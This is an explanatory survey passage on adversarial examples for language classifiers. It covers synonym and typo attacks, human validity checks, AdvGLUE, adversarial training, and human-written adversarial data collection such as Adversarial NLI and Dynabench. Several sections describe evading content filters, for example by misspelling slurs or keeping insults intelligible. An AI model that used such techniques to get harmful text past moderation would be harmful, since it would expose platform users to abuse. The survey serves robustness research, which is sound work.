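These results are compatible with the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues found for preserved meaning, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked about meaning directly, and TextFooler's texts averaged only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. A synonym swap is less likely to change the correct answer when the task is to judge overall sentiment than when the answer depends on a single detail.

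Changing more words, up to 40% of a text, had no measurable effect on whether people chose the original label. Capping the number of changes, as many attacks do, is therefore a poor way to ensure validity.

More changes made readers more suspicious. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52% of the changed words. Suspicion also seems to depend heavily on clarity, since participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

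The study covered only sentiment in texts of up to 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts that were spread evenly across attacks and amounts of change, so 28% is not the share of invalid examples that any one attack would normally produce.

### How many examples pass a human check?

A benchmark needs correct labels, or it penalises models for right answers. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by attacking examples from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, and then filtering the results. It covers sentiment, duplicate questions and three forms of inference.

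Wang and colleagues filtered the word-level attacks in two stages. First, a program kept only examples that fooled all three target models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five trained crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four of them chose the original label.

*Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of the machine-made examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The breakdown in its appendix doesn't support so high a figure, because most of the rejected examples never reached a person. Out of every 100 successful word-level attacks on sentiment, automatic filters removed 62 for failing to transfer to other models and 16 for changing too many words. Annotators saw the other 22, kept 10 and rejected 12, eight because too few annotators agreed on a label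 and four because they agreed on a label that differed from the original. Across the five tasks, annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples that reached them.

Even that range partly reflects how difficult the tasks are. On unaltered examples from MNLI, one of the inference sets, the trained workers were individually right 80.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of the unaltered examples would fail the same check.

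People accepted typos far more often than synonyms. They rejected about 22% of the sentiment examples they saw from TextBugger, which introduces misspellings, compared with 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Readers notice a misspelling like "bybble" but still know it stands for "bubble", while a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence even when the new word looks normal.

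TextFooler did much worse here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where people usually agreed with the original label. One likely reason is that the examples here had already been filtered for transfer, which kept only those that fooled several models. An edit that reverses the sentiment of a review will change every accurate model's answer, so this filter raises the share of invalid examples.

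The finished test set has 4,978 examples from quite different sources:

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 2,546 | 51% |
| Sentence-level edits | 1,685 | 34% |
| "Human-crafted" examples | 747 | 15% |

The broad "human-crafted" label includes 497 examples built from expert-designed templates and 57 based on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Only 193 come from a project in which people wrote new inputs to fool a model. Wang and colleagues did not run their own check on the human-crafted examples because they considered the labels already guaranteed by the examples' construction or earlier annotation. They made the same exception for 1,013 of the sentence-level examples, which add a distraction such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".

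DeBERTa, the best model tested, averaged 92.7 on ordinary GLUE but 60.9 on the AdvGLUE benchmark. It scored between 63% and 75% on the various word-level edits but only 22.8% on the 193 examples that people wrote to fool a model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 193 examples all come from one three-way inference task, while the word-level figures average over several tasks. A single AdvGLUE score combines all these sources, so it can't show which kind of input a model has trouble with.

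### Does training on perturbed text help?

Invalid examples can also harm adversarial training, where each altered text keeps the original's label. If the review about the "sappy motorbike" is labeled positive, the model learns from a wrong label.

In the early experiments described above, Alzantot and colleagues found no gain in robustness, while Jin and colleagues found a modest one. Morris and colleagues ran the loose and strict versions of TextFooler on the same 9,595 short film reviews. The loose version produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and adding them to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews. The strict version produced only 825, and adding these raised accuracy slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Robustness varied widely between training runs, so Morris and colleagues think Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model and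 seen an improvement by chance.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, had more success with A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". A2T makes new adversarial examples against the current model before each adversarial pass through the training data, rather than preparing them all in advance. Most attacks on text are too slow for this. TextFooler needs a separate run of the model for every word it ranks, whereas A2T ranks all the words from a single gradient computation. A2T also uses a smaller model to check similarity. It took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 288 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi saved more time by aiming for only a fifth as many adversarial examples as training examples in each pass. They gave the original and altered texts equal weight in the loss.

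They then attacked BERT again, both with A2T's own attack and with TextFooler. The table gives success rates before and after adversarial training:

| Dataset | A2T's own attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

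Training helped a lot against the attack used in training but very little against TextFooler, except on long film reviews. Some of TextFooler's remaining successes are presumably invalid examples, which more training should not fix. But the model also seems to learn particular edits more than synonyms in general. On long film reviews, the retrained BERT correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the original BERT, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

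Some of the protection did not depend on adversarial examples. When Yoo and Qi instead added ordinary paraphrases to the training data, made by translating reviews into German and back, the success rate of A2T's attack on long film reviews fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

A2T avoided the loss of accuracy that often comes with adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, though never by much more than half a point. Accuracy on data from a different source also rose in six of the eight.

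The choice of replacement words mattered. Yoo and Qi tested a variant that took its replacements from a masked language model, as BAE and CLARE do, and it lowered ordinary accuracy in all eight combinations, by as much as 3 points. They think such a model often proposes words that change the meaning. This could also explain why RoBERTa was more vulnerable than BERT to the variant's attack, despite being more accurate. If an edit changes the correct label, the more accurate model is more likely to predict the new label, which the attack counts as an error.

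### Do the changes have to go unnoticed?

People may call a change to a text imperceptible because the text still looks the same or because it still means the same. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that some attacks aim for the first and others for the second. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs either.

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers usually don't need to hide their edits. Someone who wants to get an insult past an automatic filter needs readers to understand it, even if they may notice the odd spelling. A synonym attack can obscure the message. In one of the paper's examples, it replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and made the rest of an offensive joke unintelligible.

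Chen and colleagues therefore rank small changes and fluent language below the other goals of an attack on a filter, which are fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. They add that many published attacks are also unrealistic because they need the model's confidence scores or hundreds of queries, whereas someone posting to a website usually learns only whether the post got through.

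The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes almost the opposite position to Chen and colleagues, who hold that quality matters in training but that attackers can do without it. The survey says that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so edits that produce them are unlikely to work against a real system and are acceptable only for making a model more robust.

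Much of the disagreement depends on what the reader wants. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally copied document, know that somebody has altered it to evade detection, and don't mind as long as they can read it. Chen and colleagues' position is strong in cases like this, and with insults, where the reader doesn't have to be deceived.

Fake reviews and phishing emails are different because they have to fool the reader as well as get past the filter. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) raise both cases against Chen and colleagues in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, and point out that security courses teach people to look for errors in suspicious emails. Chen and colleagues had conceded that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent.

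An edit doesn't have to be invisible to avoid suspicion, which Tonni and colleagues treat as a matter of degree. One of their examples is a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". If "graced" becomes "gaced", a reader will probably assume it is a typo. TextFooler changes the opening to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which hardly anyone would write by accident.

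The label must still be correct. Chen and colleagues rank preserving the harmful meaning among an attacker's first priorities, and a wrong label does damage in testing and training however natural the text sounds. Visible typos are acceptable for both purposes if readers can still work out the words, especially since real users make them too. Garbled synonyms are harder to justify in a test of how a model handles ordinary users, because almost nobody would write such sentences, even if the label is right.

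## What makes a human-written adversarial example different?

An attack that edits an existing text keeps the original's label, which may no longer be correct after the edit. A person who writes a new text has no label to copy and must choose one that other people will accept.

The two kinds of adversarial example therefore need separate definitions. A perturbation attack, as defined earlier, starts with an input x that the model f correctly labels y. It looks for an x′ within a distance ε of x that f gets wrong, and assumes that y is still the correct label. In text, the limit ε might be a maximum share of changed words. A human-written adversarial example is an input x that a person composes to fool the model, with a label y such that

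people confirm that y is correct for x, and f(x) ≠ y

The second definition doesn't refer to an earlier text or a distance. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition. The writer wants a question whose answer is the composer Johannes Brahms. The first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who is mentioned in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, and the question-answering system answers correctly. The writer then replaces Pohl's name with his position, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds a detail about the music. The system now answers Frédéric Chopin. The rewrite keeps the clue about Pohl, but its wording could differ from the first draft by any amount. The writer also chose the correct answer before starting to write, rather than taking it from an existing question.

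For tasks without fixed labels, researchers have to decide when a model's answer is wrong and when other people's answers confirm the writer's. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) asked people to write questions about a passage and highlight the correct answers. The model got a question right if the F1 between its answer and the highlighted one was above 40%, so "New York City" counted as correct when the writer had highlighted "New York". A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer, and between 83% and 88% of the questions checked this way passed.

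| | Perturbation | Human-written example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An input the model gets right | None needed |
| Source of the correct label | The original input | The writer, with a check by other people |
| Cost | Mostly computing time | Pay for writers and checkers |
| Variety | Whatever the editing rule can produce | Whatever the writers think of |
| What a failure shows | A particular edit changed the answer | The model fails where people succeed, often for unclear reasons |
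| Can robustness be guaranteed? | Sometimes, for the permitted edits | No |

### What changes without an original

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a distance limit lets a computer score altered inputs with no new labelling. Without the limit, people have to judge each input.

Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, including training and checking, or about 75 cents each. The price rises when the model is harder to fool. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to attack a classifier that flags story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Without special tools, the contractors took an average of 20 minutes per successful attack. TextFooler, by comparison, took about 17 seconds per film review.

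Human-written adversarial examples are more varied than automatic ones. A rule that swaps synonyms can only reveal errors in handling synonyms, and Wallace and colleagues argue that automatic examples are never more diverse than the rule or model that generates them. Quizbowl writers make questions difficult through their content, for instance by requiring the system to combine several facts. But failures on new questions are harder to diagnose. When changing "runner" to "racer" flips an answer, comparing the two versions shows that the substitution caused the error. A new question has no earlier version to compare it with, so the model may have failed because of its vocabulary, its reasoning or both.

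A fixed set of permitted edits also makes it possible to prove that none of them changes a model's answer. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, the sentence has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, and someone could in principle run the model on all of them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) cites methods that certify image classifiers against limited pixel changes. Such a proof is of little use if some of the permitted edits change the correct label. Nobody can list every question that a person might write, so writers' failure to fool a model shows only that those writers didn't find a way.

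### How the concept widened

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) already defined adversarial examples broadly, as any inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. The definition doesn't mention an original input or a limit on the distance from it, although most research at the time still dealt with small changes to images.

In the same year, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reported on a competition called Build It Break It, The Language Edition. "Builders" made systems that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. "Breakers" then tried to find the limits of those systems with minimal pairs, each made up of a supplied sentence and an edited version of it. One example pairs "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", which a simple system might call negative because of the word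 "mad". The edit could keep the correct label or change it. Breakers had seen the systems' answers to 500 other sentences, but they didn't see the answers to their own edits while they worked.

A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. To reward breakers for beating good systems, the organisers multiplied the share of a team's pairs that broke each system by that system's accuracy on ordinary reviews, then averaged the results. If 40% of a team's pairs broke a system that was 80% accurate, that system contributed 32 points to the team's average. Two teams that devised their edits by hand scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated their edits with neural networks, with some human selection or correction, scored 19.3 and 7.5. Four teams are too few to compare people with machines in general.

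One handwritten pair broke all six systems. It changed "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace" to "just willing enough", turning the criticism into a compliment. But Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable. They recommended having outsiders check disputed labels and suggested letting breakers write both sentences from scratch. These proposals come close to the later idea of a human-written adversarial example.

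Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar position from computer security. They adopted OpenAI's definition and asked what a real attacker would be free to do. Their answer has five levels:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and can change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and can change it visibly, as long as its content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind.
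- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker can submit anything that looks real to an observer.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker can submit anything that carries the required content, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker can submit anything. A thief who wants to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone doesn't care what the input looks like.

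Human-written adversarial examples are closest to content-constrained inputs, since the writer can choose any text that clearly has the intended label. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed an indistinguishable perturbation, although most defences they surveyed addressed a similar threat.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that protection against small changes may not extend to larger ones. They tested a network for handwritten digits, trained by Mądry and colleagues, that nobody had broken within its own limit on pixel changes. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts. People can still read the digits in both cases.

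Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no limit on an image's distance from an original. Entrants would submit a model that labels an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would get full access to the model and could send in any image. An attack would succeed only if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. To stop models from abstaining every time, the rules required 80% accuracy on ordinary images. The first model to survive 90 days would win the main prize. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably label any image as one, the other or neither. Agreement between judges replaced the distance limit as the way to ensure that the model's answer was wrong.

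The word "unrestricted" now also has a narrower use. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an edited version of an original image that people give the same label and don't rate as noticeably more altered. They exclude images that an attacker generates from scratch. A newly written quiz question would be unrestricted in Brown and colleagues' sense but not in this one.

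### Similar data with a different purpose

Experts also write challenge sets, which are small collections of difficult examples designed to test specific abilities rather than to fool a particular model. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 English sentences to be translated into French. One of them, "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", tests whether the French verb agrees with its subject, "calls". The three researchers drew on their knowledge of both languages and of the weaknesses of older systems, but a sentence did not have to make any system fail to be included. Google's system handled 68% of the targeted difficulties correctly.

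A contrast set consists of small edits to a test example that usually change its correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start with a caption that correctly describes two chow dogs in a pair of photographs. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the caption false, and a model passes only if it is right about every version. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", because an adversarial edit is meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct label.

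That contrast applies only to perturbations, because a human-written adversarial example has no earlier label to keep or change. It differs from a contrast set in the role of the model. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because they thought that watching a model's answers would bias the set towards that model's peculiar weaknesses. They estimate that an expert can produce about 1,000 examples in a week. They also warn that contrast sets and adversarial tests can expose a model's weaknesses but cannot confirm that it has none.

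Counterfactual edits change the label too, but their main purpose is to improve training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without unnecessary changes. One editor turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Because the genre stays the same while the sentiment flips, a model trained on both versions can't use the genre to guess the sentiment. The editors spent about five minutes on each review and didn't have to fool a model. Even so, a recurrent network trained on ordinary reviews scored 79.3% on the originals and only 55.7% on the revised versions.

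Adversarial filtering uses a model to select from examples that already exist. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) explains that one method, AFLite, trains weak classifiers, removes the examples they classify easily, and repeats until a round removes very few. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents this as a way to remove examples with annotation artifacts, accidental patterns that give away the label.

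Bartolo and colleagues distinguish filtering from writing with a live model, where the writer sees the model's answer and can try something else. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) groups both under adversarial filtering because both keep the examples that a model gets wrong. That grouping is reasonable for judging a finished dataset, but the two methods differ a good deal as ways of finding weaknesses, because a filter can only choose from existing examples.

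Ordinary errors don't count as adversarial examples because nobody chose the inputs to cause them. But an attacker can exploit them through what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", submitting unaltered inputs and hoping the model gets one wrong. A photograph that causes an ordinary error in a test set can thus be an adversarial example when somebody submits it to fool the model.

### Borderline cases

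The distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to paragraphs count as perturbations because they need an existing paragraph and question. Wallace and colleagues list them alongside typos.

Misspelling a slur to get past a filter can produce either a perturbation or a human-written adversarial example. Someone who alters one word of a blocked post is perturbing it by hand. But if they write a new insult with the slur misspelled from the start, there is no original to perturb, and the post is a human-written adversarial example as long as readers recognise the insult.

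People can also make perturbations under the same rules as a computer. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mozes and colleagues in which people replaced single words while interacting with a live sentiment classifier. Their edits preserved meaning and grammar more often than automatic edits did. A person working this way can judge whether an edit changes the meaning, but has little room to introduce a new idea.

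A language model's rewrite fits neither definition well. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English texts so that machine translation systems would translate them badly. The model produced several rewrites of each text, and training favoured those that most reduced an automatic estimate of translation quality while staying grammatical, about as long as the original and broadly similar in meaning. The average estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Without this training, instructing the model to make the texts harder gave an average of 0.64.

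These rewrites start from an original sentence, but any number of words can change. A rewritten sentence needs a new translation because the original's correct answer no longer applies, and an automatic score replaces a label that people confirm. The freedom to rewrite doesn't ensure variety. When Zogaj and colleagues trained the model for too long, it repeated a few phrases that reliably caused problems, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times in its output.

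Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-3 to paraphrase their contractors' examples, kept the paraphrases that the classifier classified as safe, and had people check them. People found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases in the training data, compared with 46% of the contractors' own examples. The filtering explains part of this, because passages without an injury also pass the filter. But people found no injury in more than half of the contractors' examples, so a writer's own label is not enough. A paraphrase in which people do find an injury is a valid adversarial example, even though a language model wrote it.

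### Does "adversarial" only mean "hard and wrong"?

Without a distance limit, "adversarial" might seem to mean any input that a model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl point out that, for any model that makes errors, one could build a benchmark entirely from those errors. They argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test.

Requiring people to agree on the answer rules out many prompts that models fail. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that people should find easy, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried each of the 315 remaining prompts. For 64 of them (20%), fewer than three people got the right answer. An audit removed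 another 115 for problems such as ambiguity or an incorrect reference answer, sometimes in variants of the prompt. Fewer than half of the 315 passed both checks, although reviewers had already judged every prompt easy for people.

The writer's intent can't be seen in the text, but it changes what an error rate means. RoBERTa had an F1 of 93.6 on SQuAD's ordinary questions, yet in an experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, people trying to fool it succeeded 44% of the time. The 44% measures how easily these writers could find a failure, and it would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter one.

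Bowman and Dahl's objection still partly holds, because neither intent nor human agreement makes an example important. Whether an example is adversarial also depends on the model. The best five models that Kelly and colleagues later tested answered 96% to 98% of the final prompts correctly on a single try. Researchers also set very different standards for agreement. Brown and colleagues required every judge to agree, Kelly and colleagues required three people out of four, and Bartolo and colleagues required only one out of three. An example that one project accepts as adversarial may therefore be too hard or too ambiguous for another.

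## How do people write examples that fool a model?

To fool a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, a writer might say that the tacos "are to die for" and that it "stinks" not to be able to go back soon. Readers will recognise this as praise, but "die" and "stinks" could lead the model to label the review negative. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) uses this example to explain adversarial data collection, in which people try to fool a live model as they write.

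Projects differ in the details, but most follow roughly the same loop:

1. A writer receives a task, such as a passage to ask a question about or a label that the new example should have.
2. The writer submits an attempt and sees the model's prediction almost at once.
3. If the model is right, the writer revises the attempt or tries something else.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check the example's label.
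5. The writer earns a bonus for each example that fooled the model and passed the check.
6. Researchers retrain the model on the collected examples and start another round against the new version.

Writers who can't see a model have to guess which inputs it will get wrong. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. A strong question-answering model got 0.63% of the questions wrong when the workers saw no model, and 1.86% when they saw its answers and could earn a bonus for fooling it.

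Writers also need several attempts to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected natural language inference examples in three rounds. In the last two, writers took an average of 6.4 tries to produce a valid example that fooled the model.

If nobody checked the labels, writers could earn a bonus for fooling the model by giving wrong ones. For example, a writer could label a true statement as a contradiction, and the model's correct answer would count as an error. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. More than a third of the apparent successes failed the check, and in the later rounds about half did.

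Unless the model is retrained, writers can reuse the same trick indefinitely. But a retrained model may lose abilities it had in an earlier round. Therefore, in *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recommend testing each new model on the data from every previous round, as well as on good conventional tests.

### Quiz writers against two systems

Wallace and colleagues recruited their writers from the Quizbowl community. Quizbowl players hear a question read aloud and can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Writers put the most obscure clues first and the easiest last, so that the player who knows the most can answer first.

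That order doesn't work for a computer, which may have stored the obscure clues. A simple system can identify *Madama Butterfly* from the name of one of its arias, "Un Bel Di". It can also answer "steel" whenever a question contains "martensite", because that word appears only in questions about steel.

To help writers spot such clues, Wallace and colleagues built an interface that updated as they typed. It listed the system's five best guesses, marked where in the question the correct answer first came top, and highlighted the words that mattered most to the current guess. One of the two target systems was a recurrent network, and for this the interface estimated importance from a gradient:

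importance of word i ≈ (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here f is the network's score for its guess and vᵢ is the embedding of word i. The product estimates how much the score would fall if we replaced the embedding with zeros, which is similar to deleting the word, as TextFooler does. The other target was a retrieval system, which searches for stored text that shares words with the question. For this system, the interface highlighted the matches.

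The Brahms question from the previous section shows how a writer uses this information clue by clue. When the writer replaced Karl Ferdinand Pohl's name with his job title, the system answered Chopin. The writer then added that the composer, while spending the summer in Tutzing, had turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". With that title, the system answered correctly again, so the writer changed it to the original German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system no longer answered correctly.

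In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the retrieval system and 406 against the network. Writers who gave up could still submit a question that had not fooled the model.

To test whether the questions were too hard or badly written, Wallace and colleagues held an event where human players answered 60 of the new questions mixed with 60 from a national high school championship. Players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text unread, compared with 28.3% for the standard ones.

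Computers, including systems that no writer had targeted, did much worse on the new questions. One model, which averages the embeddings of a question's words, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but 32.4% of those written against the retrieval system. A stronger system from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017. It lost 300–30 to a team of comparable strength on forty of the questions written against the retrieval system. At a second event, seven human teams played computers on more than 400 questions written against the network and won every match.

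Questions written against the retrieval system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against the recurrent network had little effect on the retrieval system. To defeat the retrieval system, writers had to remove names that pointed to the answer, and the neural models depended on those names too. In ordinary questions, an average of 46% of names had also appeared in training questions with the same answer. This fell to 35% in questions written against the retrieval system, but only to 44% in those written against the recurrent network.

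The network could fail for more superficial reasons. It normally answered "Tiananmen Square" when a question mentioned the *World Economic Herald*. After a writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders with less and less facial hair, the newspaper's name no longer triggered that answer. In a retrieval system, by contrast, a clue that can't be matched has little effect. The model that writers try to fool therefore affects how widely their examples apply.

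The highlighting helped some writers. One removed the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question about conic sections and added a formula, and the system's answer changed to "sphere". Several said the most useful feature was seeing which clues were overused. One had not known that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna. But another writer followed the highlights at every step, failed to fool the network and gave up. This evidence comes from edit logs and interviews, with no comparison group of writers who lacked the highlights, so it can't show how large the benefit was.

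### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran the loop on a much larger scale, with ordinary crowdworkers instead of enthusiasts, and collected about 169,000 examples. Each worker received a premise several sentences long and one of the three labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but fooled the model. The interface showed the probability the model assigned to each label. Workers had five tries per premise in the first round and ten in later rounds. After fooling the model, they explained why they thought it had failed.

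Two verifiers then labelled the example. If both agreed with the writer, Nie and colleagues accepted it. If the two disagreed, a third verifier broke the tie. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the example could go only into the training data. Nie and colleagues threw out examples with no agreement. Attempts that had not fooled the model also went into the training data, unverified.

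| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models, trained on more data |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Errors after checking | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
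| Average tries per valid success | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per valid success | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

In the last two rounds, the interface picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The error rate rose slightly in the third round because the premises came from more varied sources. On Wikipedia premises alone, it fell to 6.92%.

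One premise defined a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to a ranged weapon. The writer had to contradict it and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this an entailment. The writer explained, "Melee weapons are good for hand to hand combat, but NOT ranged." One of the first two verifiers chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, so a third verifier decided the label and chose contradiction.

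Some accepted labels are debatable. In another example, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, because people usually understand "some" to mean "not all". In strict logic, anyone who shares all of something also shares some of it, so the model's answer of entailment is defensible. Such cases seem uncommon. An expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or doubtful. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label about 84–86% of the time, a rate similar to those for SNLI and MNLI, the standard inference datasets.

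### What training on each round achieved

Nie and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and MNLI, then added the adversarial data one round at a time. Each round's test examples had all fooled the model that people were writing against in that round, and random guessing would score about 33% on them.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
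| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| + round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

BERT's score of 0.0% on the first test set is by design, because the set contains only examples that version of BERT got wrong. Training on a round's data mostly improved the score on that same round. Adding the first round's data raised the score on the first test set by 44 points but on the third by only half a point. Even after training on two rounds of adversarial data, BERT did no better than chance on the third test set.

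RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds and the standard datasets, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. It is doubtful how much of this reflects better inference. When Nie and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Reading the premise therefore added less than three points on the last two rounds.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these tests are so difficult that the best models do no better than guessing from the hypothesis alone. They ruled out poor training data as the cause because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training only on the adversarial data. But the models' failure to beat such guesses also suggests that much of RoBERTa's improvement on the last two rounds, from under 26% with standard training data to between 44% and 49%, came from annotation artifacts in the wording of the hypotheses.

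Models can also learn the habits of particular writers. To test for this, Nie and colleagues kept some writers' examples out of the training data and used them only in the test set. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on the reserved writers' examples. When trained only on SNLI and MNLI, it had scored 31.1% and 31.4%, so the reserved examples were no harder to begin with. Nie and colleagues describe the difference as negligible, but several points of the gain seem to depend on training on other examples by the same writers.

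Training on the adversarial data made little difference to accuracy on standard tests. *Adversarial NLI* reports state-of-the-art results on SNLI and MNLI, but RoBERTa scored 92.6% and 91.0% with the adversarial data and had already reached 92.6% and 90.8% without it. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the standard training data with an equal number of adversarial examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on the three adversarial rounds rose by 9 to 25 points, while its scores on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than 0.1 points.

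Some of the gains extended to tests that other researchers had built. On a test of numerical reasoning, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when the training data included the adversarial examples. It gained about 4 or 5 points on antonyms and almost nothing on negation.

Verified model errors were also much more useful for training than the same number of unverified examples. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance.

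### Dynabench

In September 2020, Facebook AI (now Meta AI) launched Dynabench, a website that ran the loop for several tasks. Volunteers could write examples on the site, and researchers could connect paid crowdworkers to it. Writers saw the model's prediction and its probabilities, and could check which words had influenced the prediction. They could also explain why the label was correct and guess why the model had failed. Other people then verified the example.

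Dynabench began with four tasks, partly built on earlier projects. Kiela and colleagues give the fooling rates after checking:

| Task | Fooling rate | Examples (thousands) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41 | 4 |
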